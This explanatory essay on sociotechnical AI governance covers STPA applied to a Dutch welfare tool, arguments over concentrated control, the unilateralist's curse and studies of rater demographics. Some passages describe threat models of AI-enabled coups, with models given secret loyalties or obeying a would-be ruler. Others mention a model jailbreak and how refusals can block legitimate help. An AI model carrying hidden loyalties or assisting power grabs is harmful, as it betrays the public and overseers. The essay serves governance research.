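Engineers adapted systems thinking to accident prevention. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers first used in fields such as aviation and energy. Older safety methods mainly identify parts that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended, much as each group of miners did its own job.

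*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies the sociotechnical systems approach to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola is much simpler than a language model, since it applies legal rules that people have written into it. But it shares a problem with more advanced systems, in that the human who makes the final decision may simply accept what the software recommends.

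The analysts begin by naming the losses, the outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable. A loss can be a death, a leak of private data or damage to an organisation's reputation. For Avola, the main loss is that the city refuses benefits to someone entitled to them.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who can direct whom and what information comes back. The city's aldermen approve the system, a product owner in the city administration commissions it from a contractor, Avola makes a recommendation and a caseworker decides. Complaints and incident reports go in the opposite direction. Missing feedback is a warning sign. For example, when the city was asked in an official rights assessment how it measured Avola's errors, it answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

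The third step is to find unsafe control actions, meaning decisions or commands that could lead to a loss. Someone may fail to act when action is needed, such as a caseworker who doesn't overrule a mistaken refusal. They may also act when no action is needed, act too early or too late, or carry on for too long.

Finally, the analysts work out how this could happen. Suppose that an official database is out of date, so Avola wrongly classifies an applicant as ineligible. The caseworker trusts the software because it supposedly just applies the law. The caseworker is also busy, and disagreeing with the software may mean writing a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. The applicant complains, but the complaint goes back to the same caseworker. Unless someone looks at all the complaints together, nobody notices the pattern or asks the contractor for a correction. This scenario is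 hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence in the rights assessment that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights.

All of this follows from the first step. A city treasurer might have named a different loss, that the city pays benefits to someone who is not entitled to them, and the same diagram would then have led to different conclusions:

| | Loss: an entitled person gets nothing | Loss: a person who is not entitled gets paid |
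|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The caseworker accepts a mistaken refusal | The caseworker overrules a correct refusal |
| Possible cause | Disagreeing with Avola takes time and invites scrutiny | Disagreeing with Avola is too easy |
| Role of the quality-assurance check | A hazard, because it discourages caseworkers from correcting errors | A safeguard, because it discourages unjustified payments |
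| Likely remedy | Let caseworkers overrule refusals more freely | Require a second signature |

A city has good reason to avoid both losses, but STPA does not determine how many wrongful refusals are worth one wrongful payment. The same difficulty arises with chatbots. If the only loss listed is that a model helps someone make a poison, refusing to answer is always safe. If the list also includes a nurse being unable to find out how to treat a poisoned patient, some refusals become unsafe control actions. The nurse's problem is more likely to be included if nurses help write the list, but engineers usually carry out STPA with people inside the system, such as its designers, managers and operators.

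### What would change hands

Sociotechnical proposals for AI differ in whether they would redistribute control over the agenda, information, authority or ownership. Most focus on the agenda, meaning what evaluators look for. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the New York research institute Data & Society, summarises two influential examples.

The first is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and colleagues. Abstraction means leaving out detail to make a problem manageable, and computer scientists often leave out everything except a model's inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues warn that this can lead to five "traps", including ignoring the social setting, overlooking how a new tool changes the system it enters, and assuming that a technical solution must exist. They recommend including people in the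 analysis. For example, a test of Avola's recommendations alone would miss the caseworker's reluctance to disagree with them.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues turned a similar idea into a three-layer framework for evaluating generative AI. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, evaluators at the capability layer would measure how often its answers are wrong. At the human interaction layer, they would study whether people believe the wrong answers and act on them, which could vary with age, education or language. At the systemic layer, they would look at wider effects, such as whether clinics close or emergency departments become crowded. The second and third layers require evidence from people who are not involved in capability tests, but a developer could use all three layers and still choose every test itself.

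*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) addresses governments as well as companies. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote it as Britain was putting £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and planning a summit on AI safety. They warned that research priorities were already forming around a technical agenda that could not answer critical questions, and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. They want a wider range of people to influence that agenda, which would involve people earlier than raters or red teamers normally are.

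The Avola study mainly redistributed information. Its eight participants were municipal staff, researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and staff from civil society organisations. Six of them annotated a map of Avola and its surroundings, which de Troya and colleagues had drafted largely from the city's public register of algorithms. Municipal staff added the chain of political authority above the tool. Civil society staff added complaint channels missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the courts. They also asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments, since the register recorded only that the assessments had taken place.

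De Troya and colleagues say that the register alone would not have revealed the loss scenarios they found. This is believable but a weak test, because the register contained so little. They also had internal documents and staff interviews, and they did not compare their results with those of safety engineers working without the participants. No participant gained any power over Avola. The researchers thought STPA too complex for the workshops, so they asked participants to concentrate on the map and completed the other steps themselves, including the list of losses, guided by the participants' contributions.

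*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, mainly about authority. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a score for a model's performance.) Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure. They were free to speak, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions, and that an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive.

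Kroll and colleagues find a partial model in site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large websites running. A company sets an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate, and delays new features once a service has used it up. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An AI developer could similarly commit to postponing a release if red teamers found more than a certain number of serious failures. This would give more authority to safety staff, though not to the public. Error budgets also work partly because outages cost the company money. When safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues say, regulation or some other outside force has to constrain the company.

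Kroll and colleagues also claim that people with different backgrounds and roles notice different hazards. Their example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the skin. Most models are far less accurate on darker skin, but US regulators acknowledged this in a formal alert only in 2021, after work in which Black engineers played a large part. The example is good, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the link between diversity and safety needs more empirical study. Their wider argument has a similar weakness. They reason backwards from disasters to their causes, but rushed schedules and suppressed warnings may be just as common in organisations that never had a disaster.

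Few of the proposals address ownership. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, come closest. They suggest treating AI models less as proprietary products and more as shared systems. They build on participatory design, which Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed in the 1970s on the principle that workers have a democratic right to shape the tools they use. But they concede that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale to training the largest models, since training one can cost more than a billion dollars. They focus instead on systems that people adapt from those models for a particular school, farm or factory. Frontier developers would therefore still make the decisions about the underlying models, including most of the decisions that affect catastrophic risk.

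### The dispute over what "safety" covers

In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals, communities and the most vulnerable. Many people welcomed the reference to current harms, but Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI". The term mattered because governments were about to create institutes and fund research under that name.

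Critics of AI safety complain that the field focuses on a distant catastrophe while AI already harms Black and Brown communities. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI safety ought to concentrate on current harms that fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. One of their examples is an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Another example comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that found three major facial-recognition classifiers to be far less accurate for women of colour. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions draw attention away from systems already in use.

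Some of the criticism concerns who has shaped the field. Data & Society's reading list includes a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe a close-knit community that connects AI safety with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and with fears of human extinction. They say the community gained influence through career advice, online forums, prize competitions and the media. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* adds that fear of China can lead to restrictions on computer chips being treated as a "safety" measure. Rising tension with China might increase the risk of catastrophe as much as reduce it, but the word "safety" hides that political trade-off.

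The claim that present harms deserve more attention has better support than the claim that concern about catastrophe takes attention away from them. Lazar and Nelson pointed out that major AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current harms even as they reportedly invested in AI safety, but the companies might have made those cuts anyway to save money. The Responsible Scaling Policy's focus on catastrophe does not settle the question either, because Anthropic has other policies for other harms. The jailbreak of Fable 5 also suggests that catastrophic risks are less "distant" than they were in 2023. If someone used AI to cause a pandemic, it would harm Black and Brown communities too.

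Others reply that the two agendas overlap. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 workshop at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that different priorities have caused conflict between such groups, but finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that a society unable to prevent today's harms is badly prepared to trace and control larger ones.

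The case for overlap is strongest for institutions and methods. Giving outside researchers access to models, publishing incident reports and protecting whistleblowers would help expose both a biased welfare tool and a model that gives dangerous help to terrorists. The case is weaker for priorities. Nearly everyone wants AI to be beneficial, but an evaluation team of ten people must still decide how many will work on pathogens and how many on discrimination. STPA can list both a pandemic and a wrongful refusal of benefits as losses, but people have to decide which comes first.

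### Vagueness, experts and conflicts of interest

"Sociotechnical" can mean very little. Mumford acknowledges that people have interpreted joint optimisation in many ways. From the 1980s, car manufacturers adopted lean production, which borrowed the language of teams and multiple skills but standardised the work and made it faster and more stressful. Allsop and Wray argue in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry* that modern "teamwork" differs from the miners' group work in the balance of power, and so in who gets to define the relationship. An AI company could similarly add a sociologist to a review board and call the result sociotechnical without changing who makes the decisions. Academic definitions don't always help. Kroll and colleagues include "cultural practices and beliefs" and political-economic forces in their definition of an AI system,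 which leaves little outside it.

STPA is the best answer to this objection because it produces a list of specific actions and causes that someone else can check. However, Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed such a model becomes, the more likely people are to assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis. They also consider it an open question whether the theory behind STPA works for AI systems, which learn much of their behaviour from examples instead of following a specified procedure.

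Another complaint is that experts remain in charge. Kroll and colleagues criticise society's reliance on an unrepresentative technical elite, but part of their remedy is to listen more to experts in sociotechnical systems and safety. De Troya and colleagues call safety science "largely expert-led", and their study involved professionals but nobody who had applied for benefits. They reply that people who know a system has harmed them may still need legal or technical help to prove it, which ombudsmen and campaigners can provide. This is reasonable, but the ombudsman's staff had doubts about the maps. One called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work on the human interest, and another noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the map's only human connection.

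The early history shows that experts do not have to lead. The Haighmoor miners worked out their own staffing before any researcher arrived. In Ahmedabad, a Tavistock researcher only mentioned, through an interpreter, the idea of a group of workers taking charge of a group of looms, and the weavers came back the next day with a scheme. But the weavers already understood looms, while someone who has been refused benefits may know exactly how the refusal affected them and nothing about the database that caused it. That person would need more help to take part on equal terms.

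The most serious objection is that the approach does not say who should win when interests conflict. Joint optimisation works well when both sides can gain, as in Durham, where the men had fewer accidents and the board got more coal. More up-to-date records would likewise reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments in the Dutch city. Once such improvements run out, someone has to choose between the interests of the claimant and those of the treasurer, and the early researchers had little to offer on how to make that choice. When a new chairman ended a promising project in the East Midlands coalfield, Trist attributed the setback partly to unconscious envy of the innovators, though he also gave the simpler explanation that granting workers more autonomy was unpopular.

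Workers who gained lasting influence often had legal backing. Mumford describes how Norway gave workers a legal right to demand jobs that offered variety, learning and some power to decide. From 1977, a Swedish law on joint regulation meant unions no longer had to rely on management's goodwill. In West Germany, employers needed the agreement of the works council, which represented employees, for any plan to reorganise work. But sociotechnical consultants in other countries criticised the German programme because it left everything to the unions and gave shop-floor workers no part in the discussions.

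## Arguments about concentrating control in one group

A company that shares a decision voluntarily can stop sharing it at any time. Unless a law or contract prevents that, control stays concentrated, meaning that one company, government or small group can decide without anyone else's consent. Even people who run AI companies say this worries them, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. But some of the best arguments for concentrated control come from people who fear a catastrophe. They argue that each additional party able to release a dangerous model is another that can make a mistake.

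### Blind spots and conflicts of interest

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s. They would have had worse moral defects than today's systems, and many people at the time would have seen no problem. A company that asked its own staff to test such a system could have declared it safe in good faith. Civil rights activists would probably have objected, but they might have been outvoted on a panel that mirrored the American public.

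A group with a conflict of interest may see a problem and still have a reason to play it down. In September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Moving the decision to a government would change the conflict of interest but might not remove it, since a government may want a model for its army as much as a company wants it for its customers.

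### Domination

Republican political philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) object to concentrated control even if the group in control has no blind spots, no conflict of interest, and always decides well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains their view with the example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. Republicans say these slaves are unfree because the master could interfere at any moment, whether or not he does. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, the slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to keep the master in a good mood would become freer still, which republicans find absurd.

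*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's three-part test for domination to AI companies. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. Hamilton's examples come from advertising and social media. In one, a man shopping secretly for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise give him away to his partner. He has changed his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him.

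That case is mild because a browser setting solves it. Customers who can switch to a rival chatbot also have some power over the company. The argument is stronger for people who never chose the product, such as patients whose hospital has built its records around one company's model.

Some philosophers object that "domination" is just an obscure name for the risk of interference. Pettit replies that we can reduce that risk by making a master a better person or by limiting his power over his slaves, but only limiting his power makes the slaves freer. For an AI company, the equivalent choice is between appointing more thoughtful executives and giving someone else the power to block them.

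Republican theorists disagree about what kind of control keeps power from being arbitrary. On one account, effective rules that everyone knows are enough if they reliably control the power. A strict law would then suffice, even if few people took part in writing it, while a safety policy that the company can amend would give weaker protection. On the other account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, so Bob has power over her on terms she set.

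*Automatic Authorities* (2024) adds objections based on social equality and collective self-determination. It holds that these apply even when someone uses AI for noble ends, and that good results alone cannot answer them. Whoever holds the power must also use it legitimately and with proper authority. This is a serious argument for sharing control, but it gives no reason to expect fewer accidents, since a well-meaning group with sole control might also run AI very safely.

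### Lock-in

People have usually been able to outlive a bad ruler. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may change this. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A dominant government could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and store copies of the AGI in many places. It could also build police and military robots that obey the constitution. From time to time, it could reload the original AGI to check that later versions had not drifted. The essay compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

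In response to the objection that no regime in history has managed anything like it, the essay argues that past rulers lost control because they died, made mistakes, or faced new inventions and foreign rivals. It adds that advanced AI could weaken all of these causes. A ruler would also not need the whole apparatus at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty.

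According to the essay, control by one person or group makes this worse, because moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views, and a dictator never has to face opposing ones. *The value of moral diversity* argues that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the powerful, and so less chance for people with different values to trade concessions or improve one another's thinking.

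The argument depends on technology that may not work as described, particularly AGI that stays loyal for centuries. Sharing power would not rule out lock-in either, since the same essay suggests that two countries could bind each other indefinitely with an AGI-enforced treaty. Powerful people who are sincerely worried about the future may want lock-in, because leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists will run it.

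### Seizing power with AI's help

A group might also use AI to take control it does not yet have. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do their work could remove this obstacle. The paper describes three dangers: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, and a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

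Anthropic accepts much of this in the document that sets out how it wants its model Claude to behave. The document asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic makes the request. This instruction is sensible, but it is a fragile substitute for soldiers who might refuse orders. Soldiers decide separately, whereas copies of one model are likely to refuse or comply together, so a single successful alteration to the model could make every copy comply.

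*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company might gain that power. The leading developers are now within a few months of each other. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in capability. The police and the army might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

Others think governments are the greater danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving the leader of an AI company account for only about 8%, because a company would have to get past its own government. The percentages come largely from gut feeling, so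 they should not carry much weight, but the reasoning behind the ranking is plausible. If it is right, nationalising the AI companies would remove one of the obstacles to a head of government taking control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone making that argument also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson and colleagues explain how one of these means, subordinates refusing orders, could fail, but the failure of courts, elections and rival companies needs separate explanations.

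### What a single decision-maker does better

A single decision-maker can be quicker, but only for decisions to act. If five parties must all approve a software patch, it can't be released until the slowest of them approves it, and attackers with AI tools may strike before then. When any one of five parties can halt a system, it can be halted as soon as the first of them notices a problem.

Secrets are also safer with fewer people. If five reviewers read the recipe for a toxin and each independently has a 10% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one leaks it is 41%. But limiting access does not always protect a secret, and it has political drawbacks. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together without needing a leak from anyone with access, and published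 it. They argued that secrecy had let a security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny.

When one group controls a decision, it is easier to know whom to blame. When a dozen committees have each approved part of a release, every member can truthfully say that somebody else could have stopped it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Dividing power among many people protects against tyranny, but it also gives each of them an excuse for negligence. Clear responsibility does little good, though, if nobody can punish the person responsible.

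The remaining advantage of a single project is that it would have no domestic rival to race against. Companies that fear being overtaken may cut short their safety work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this proposal and finds the benefits doubtful. Regulation could slow a race between Western companies, and competition gives them reasons to scrutinise one another's systems. A merger might prompt China to centralise and speed up too. One project would have fewer security systems for spies to attack, but it would be a more tempting target.

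Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance because of the power it would concentrate, though it calls the question very unclear. A single project could adopt checks and balances, but it would keep them by choice, whereas competing companies check one another because they have to survive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes the middle position that if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, it is more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run it, under an explicitly temporary arrangement.

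Cotra considers trying to keep several companies level with one another, but notes that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would need to verify compliance with both requirements, which would itself be a small step away from concentrated control.

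### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 an Australian landowner named Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate a general problem. Suppose that several people can each take some action, that all of them want what is best for everyone, and that each acts if the benefits seem to exceed the harms. Their estimates contain errors. The person who acts will be the one with the most optimistic estimate, which is probably too high. If each of N people has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful action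 for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This gets closer to 1 as N grows. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for it to happen.

In the model, each person's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, four people are enough to make the chance of a mistake about 50%. If it is −3, the chance is under 1% even with five people, because errors that large are rare. The curse is therefore worst for actions whose harm is easy to miss. This is a concern for AI because an AI system's most dangerous abilities may be the ones that testers overlook.

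Someone who understands the unilateralist's curse can escape it without giving up the power to act, by requiring a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however rational. But people have to know roughly how many others are in their position, and a company racing its rivals has a strong motive to skip the adjustment.

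*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. The hardest case for Bostrom and colleagues is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so deferring to the majority would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may simply be more memorable than harmful ones. They also suggest that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to read the papers. They concede a good deal with this second reply, because the right answer then depends on who gets to vote.

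### Five parties and one release

A single decision-maker is one of several possible remedies for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, under which only the tallest person may act, would remove the group's bias towards acting. But a simple example shows that other remedies work better.

Suppose that five parties assess an AI model that is in fact too dangerous to release, and that each has an independent probability of 0.1 of judging it safe. If any one of them may release it, the model stays unreleased only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The chance of a bad release is therefore 0.41. If a majority must agree, at least three have to make the same mistake:

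10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

If all five must agree, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

Now suppose the model is safe, and each party has the same 0.1 probability of judging it dangerous. If release requires unanimous approval, one mistaken party can block it, so the probability of losing a good release is again 0.41.

| Who must agree to a release | Dangerous releases that go ahead | Safe releases blocked |
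|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any two | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Any three (a majority) | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Any four | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |
| One party that decides alone | 10% | 10% |

A single decision-maker does better than five parties who can each release the model, but much worse than the same five deciding by majority vote, who make each kind of error about one-twelfth as often. The majority's advantage is another instance of Condorcet's jury theorem and depends on the same assumptions.

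Whether to require unanimity depends on how severe the possible harm is. If 50 of 1,000 proposed releases were dangerous, unanimity would prevent about 0.4 more dangerous releases than majority rule, but would also block about 380 more safe ones. Unanimity is therefore better only if one dangerous release is at least as bad as losing about 890 safe ones. That could be true of a model that helps someone start a pandemic, but is surely false of one that occasionally gives rude answers. Requiring four of the five to agree would give about 95% of unanimity's extra protection while blocking less than a fifth as many additional safe releases.

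Vetoes fail in practice for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues describe a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can prevent an action. They mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution alone.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All of these figures assume that the parties err independently. Suppose instead that half the time they all reach the same judgement, perhaps because they rely on the same test, and that the other half of the time they judge independently. Each party is still wrong 10% of the time. The chance that a dangerous release goes ahead changes as follows:

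| Who must agree to a release | Independent judgements | Same judgement half the time | Always the same judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.86% | 5.4% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

If the parties share the same judgement half the time, requiring unanimity lets through 5,000 times as many dangerous releases as it would if they judged independently. It then barely improves on a majority vote, and still blocks about 25% of the safe releases. If the parties always think alike, five vetoes give no more protection than one.

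People with the same training, employer and assumptions are likely to make the same mistakes. People from very different backgrounds could also do so if they all had to rely on the same misleading summary from the developer. A panel that includes one engineer who has run her own tests might be safer than a panel from five continents that has read only the developer's report.

### The power to act and the power to stop

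Each additional party that can release a model alone makes a dangerous release more likely, while each additional party that must consent makes it less likely. Variety among the parties makes vetoes more effective, but when each party can act alone, it increases the chance that one of them will be reckless. As the table shows, five parties who can each release a model alone are safest when they all think alike.

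Vetoes also favour existing rules. If all five parties must agree to change a safety policy, any one of them can preserve a bad rule indefinitely, which is a modest form of lock-in. It therefore makes sense to require broader agreement for an irreversible release than for a change to the rules.

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. Those able to act are easy to identify, but limiting the vote to them excludes anyone who thought the action dangerous and so never developed the ability to take it. In AI, the companies that built the most dangerous models would have a vote, but a company that had decided against building them would not. The rule would also exclude the millions of people whom a release might harm.

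Sharing control inside one company does little, however, if its competitors remain free to act. If five companies could each release the same dangerous model, and one executive at each decides with a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one company releases it is 41%. If each company instead needs a majority of an independent five-member panel, whose members each have the same 10% chance of error, the chance falls to 4.2%. If four companies have such panels and the fifth leaves the decision to one executive, it is 13%, and most of that comes from the fifth company. Biologists once dealt with this problem by agreeing on a rule for the whole field. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar, California,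 the following February and agreed on guidelines, though they had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

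## Experiments on whether raters of different races and ethnicities judge safety differently

Recruiting raters of different races and ethnicities can keep a panel from sharing mistakes only if these groups judge the same material differently. To test this, researchers show many raters the same chatbot replies or images, ask how safe each one is, and compare the answers by group.

### Earlier work on toxic comments

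Researchers first ran such experiments on social media posts. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, and 173 people to rate a larger set of about 600. Some posts were anti-Black, some were vulgar, and some used African American English. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters' demographics correlated with how often they called the anti-Black posts offensive, but less with their ratings of vulgar posts or posts in African American English. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reports that the more conservative raters in Sap's study found anti-Black posts less toxic than other raters did, and posts in African American English more toxic.

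Also in 2022, Nitesh Goyal and colleagues had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither judge the same comments, and found that raters' identity affected how they rated comments about those identities. (Google DeepMind's STAR project later used a related idea, demographic matching, in red teaming.) An earlier study by Savannah Larimore and colleagues found that Black and White raters differed over racial slurs and topics such as police brutality. The effect of race in this early work therefore seemed to depend on whether the material was about race.

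### The DICES conversations

Google researchers extended these tests to chatbots with the DICES dataset ("Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety"). Homan and colleagues analysed its 1,340 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Between 60 and 104 of the 252 raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation by answering 16 to 24 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "unsafe" answer made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

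In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree". The chatbot replied that this was great and that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to references to lynching.

This explanation is plausible, but the percentages come from only 9 White and 16 Black raters, judging a conversation that the researchers picked as an illustration. If race made no difference, a gap this wide would appear by chance in about one in 50 conversations that divided raters as evenly as this one did.

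Combining the ratings from every conversation does not solve the problem. Ten of the raters were Indigenous. If each had judged 350 conversations, there would be 3,500 ratings but still only ten raters, and two unusually strict people could make Indigenous raters in general look strict.

### Separating people, conversations and groups

Homan and colleagues dealt with this by using a Bayesian multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum of several parts:

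tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + rater + conversation + group + error

The rater term measures how strict a rater is, and the conversation term measures how unsafe a conversation looks to people in general. If someone rates nearly everything unsafe, the model attributes most of that to the individual instead of counting each rating as independent evidence about an ethnic group.

The researchers next added group terms for race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and the study phase in which the rating took place. Each term estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. They then added interactions, which let the effect of one characteristic depend on another. For example, being a woman might make a South Asian rater stricter and an East Asian rater more lenient.

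In the Bayesian analysis, the researchers started with a wide range of possible values for each effect and used the ratings to narrow it. This produced a 95% credible interval for each effect, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right. Intervals are wider for groups with fewer raters.

The table below compares each group with White raters. A ratio above 1 means the group was more inclined to say "unsafe". Credible intervals are in brackets.

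| Group | Model without interactions | Model with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77) | 0.87 (0.36 to 2.07) |
| Black | 1.14 (0.78 to 1.70) | 0.83 (0.46 to 1.48) |
| Latine | 1.28 (0.89 to 1.86) | 0.81 (0.45 to 1.44) |
| South Asian | 3.08 (2.17 to 4.39) | 1.27 (0.82 to 2.00) |
| Indigenous | 2.27 (1.24 to 4.23) | 1.18 (0.48 to 2.98) |

Homan and colleagues conclude that race and ethnicity matter mainly in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the conversation. Every interval in the right-hand column includes 1, but this supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because in a model with interactions the figure for "South Asian" compares South Asian and White raters only in the baseline category for everything else. Here, that means men with a college degree in the first phase of the study.

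The model without interactions is better suited to testing whether groups differed overall. It shows that South Asian and Indigenous raters were more likely than White raters to say "unsafe", and East Asian raters were less likely. The two models predict the ratings about equally well, so the case for the one with interactions is not overwhelming.

Neither model shows a clear overall difference between Black and White raters. This is compatible with the ratings of the lynching conversation, because people can react strongly to a few conversations about racist violence without judging the hundreds of unrelated ones more strictly.

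### Which combinations mattered

East Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a reply unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely to. The evidence that gender affects ratings differently than it does among White raters is stronger for East Asian raters, whose interaction with gender has an interval of 0.23 to 0.93. The interval for South Asian raters, 0.87 to 2.83, is consistent with no difference.

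South Asian raters also seemed to react especially strongly to the third phase of the study, which had more unsafe conversations. Homan and colleagues took this as a sign that these raters were more sensitive to harm. But more than half of the raters in the first two phases lived in India, while all raters in the third lived in the United States. The model has no term for country, so for South Asian raters the comparison between phases is probably also a comparison between India and the United States.

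The researchers then analyzed 656 conversations that experts had graded for severity. They estimated that an Indigenous rater had a 20% chance of calling a benign conversation unsafe and a 53% chance for an extreme one. For White raters, the chance rose by only 11 percentage points between benign and extreme conversations. If this result is right, it matters because a rater who distinguishes mild cases from severe ones is more useful than one who is simply strict.

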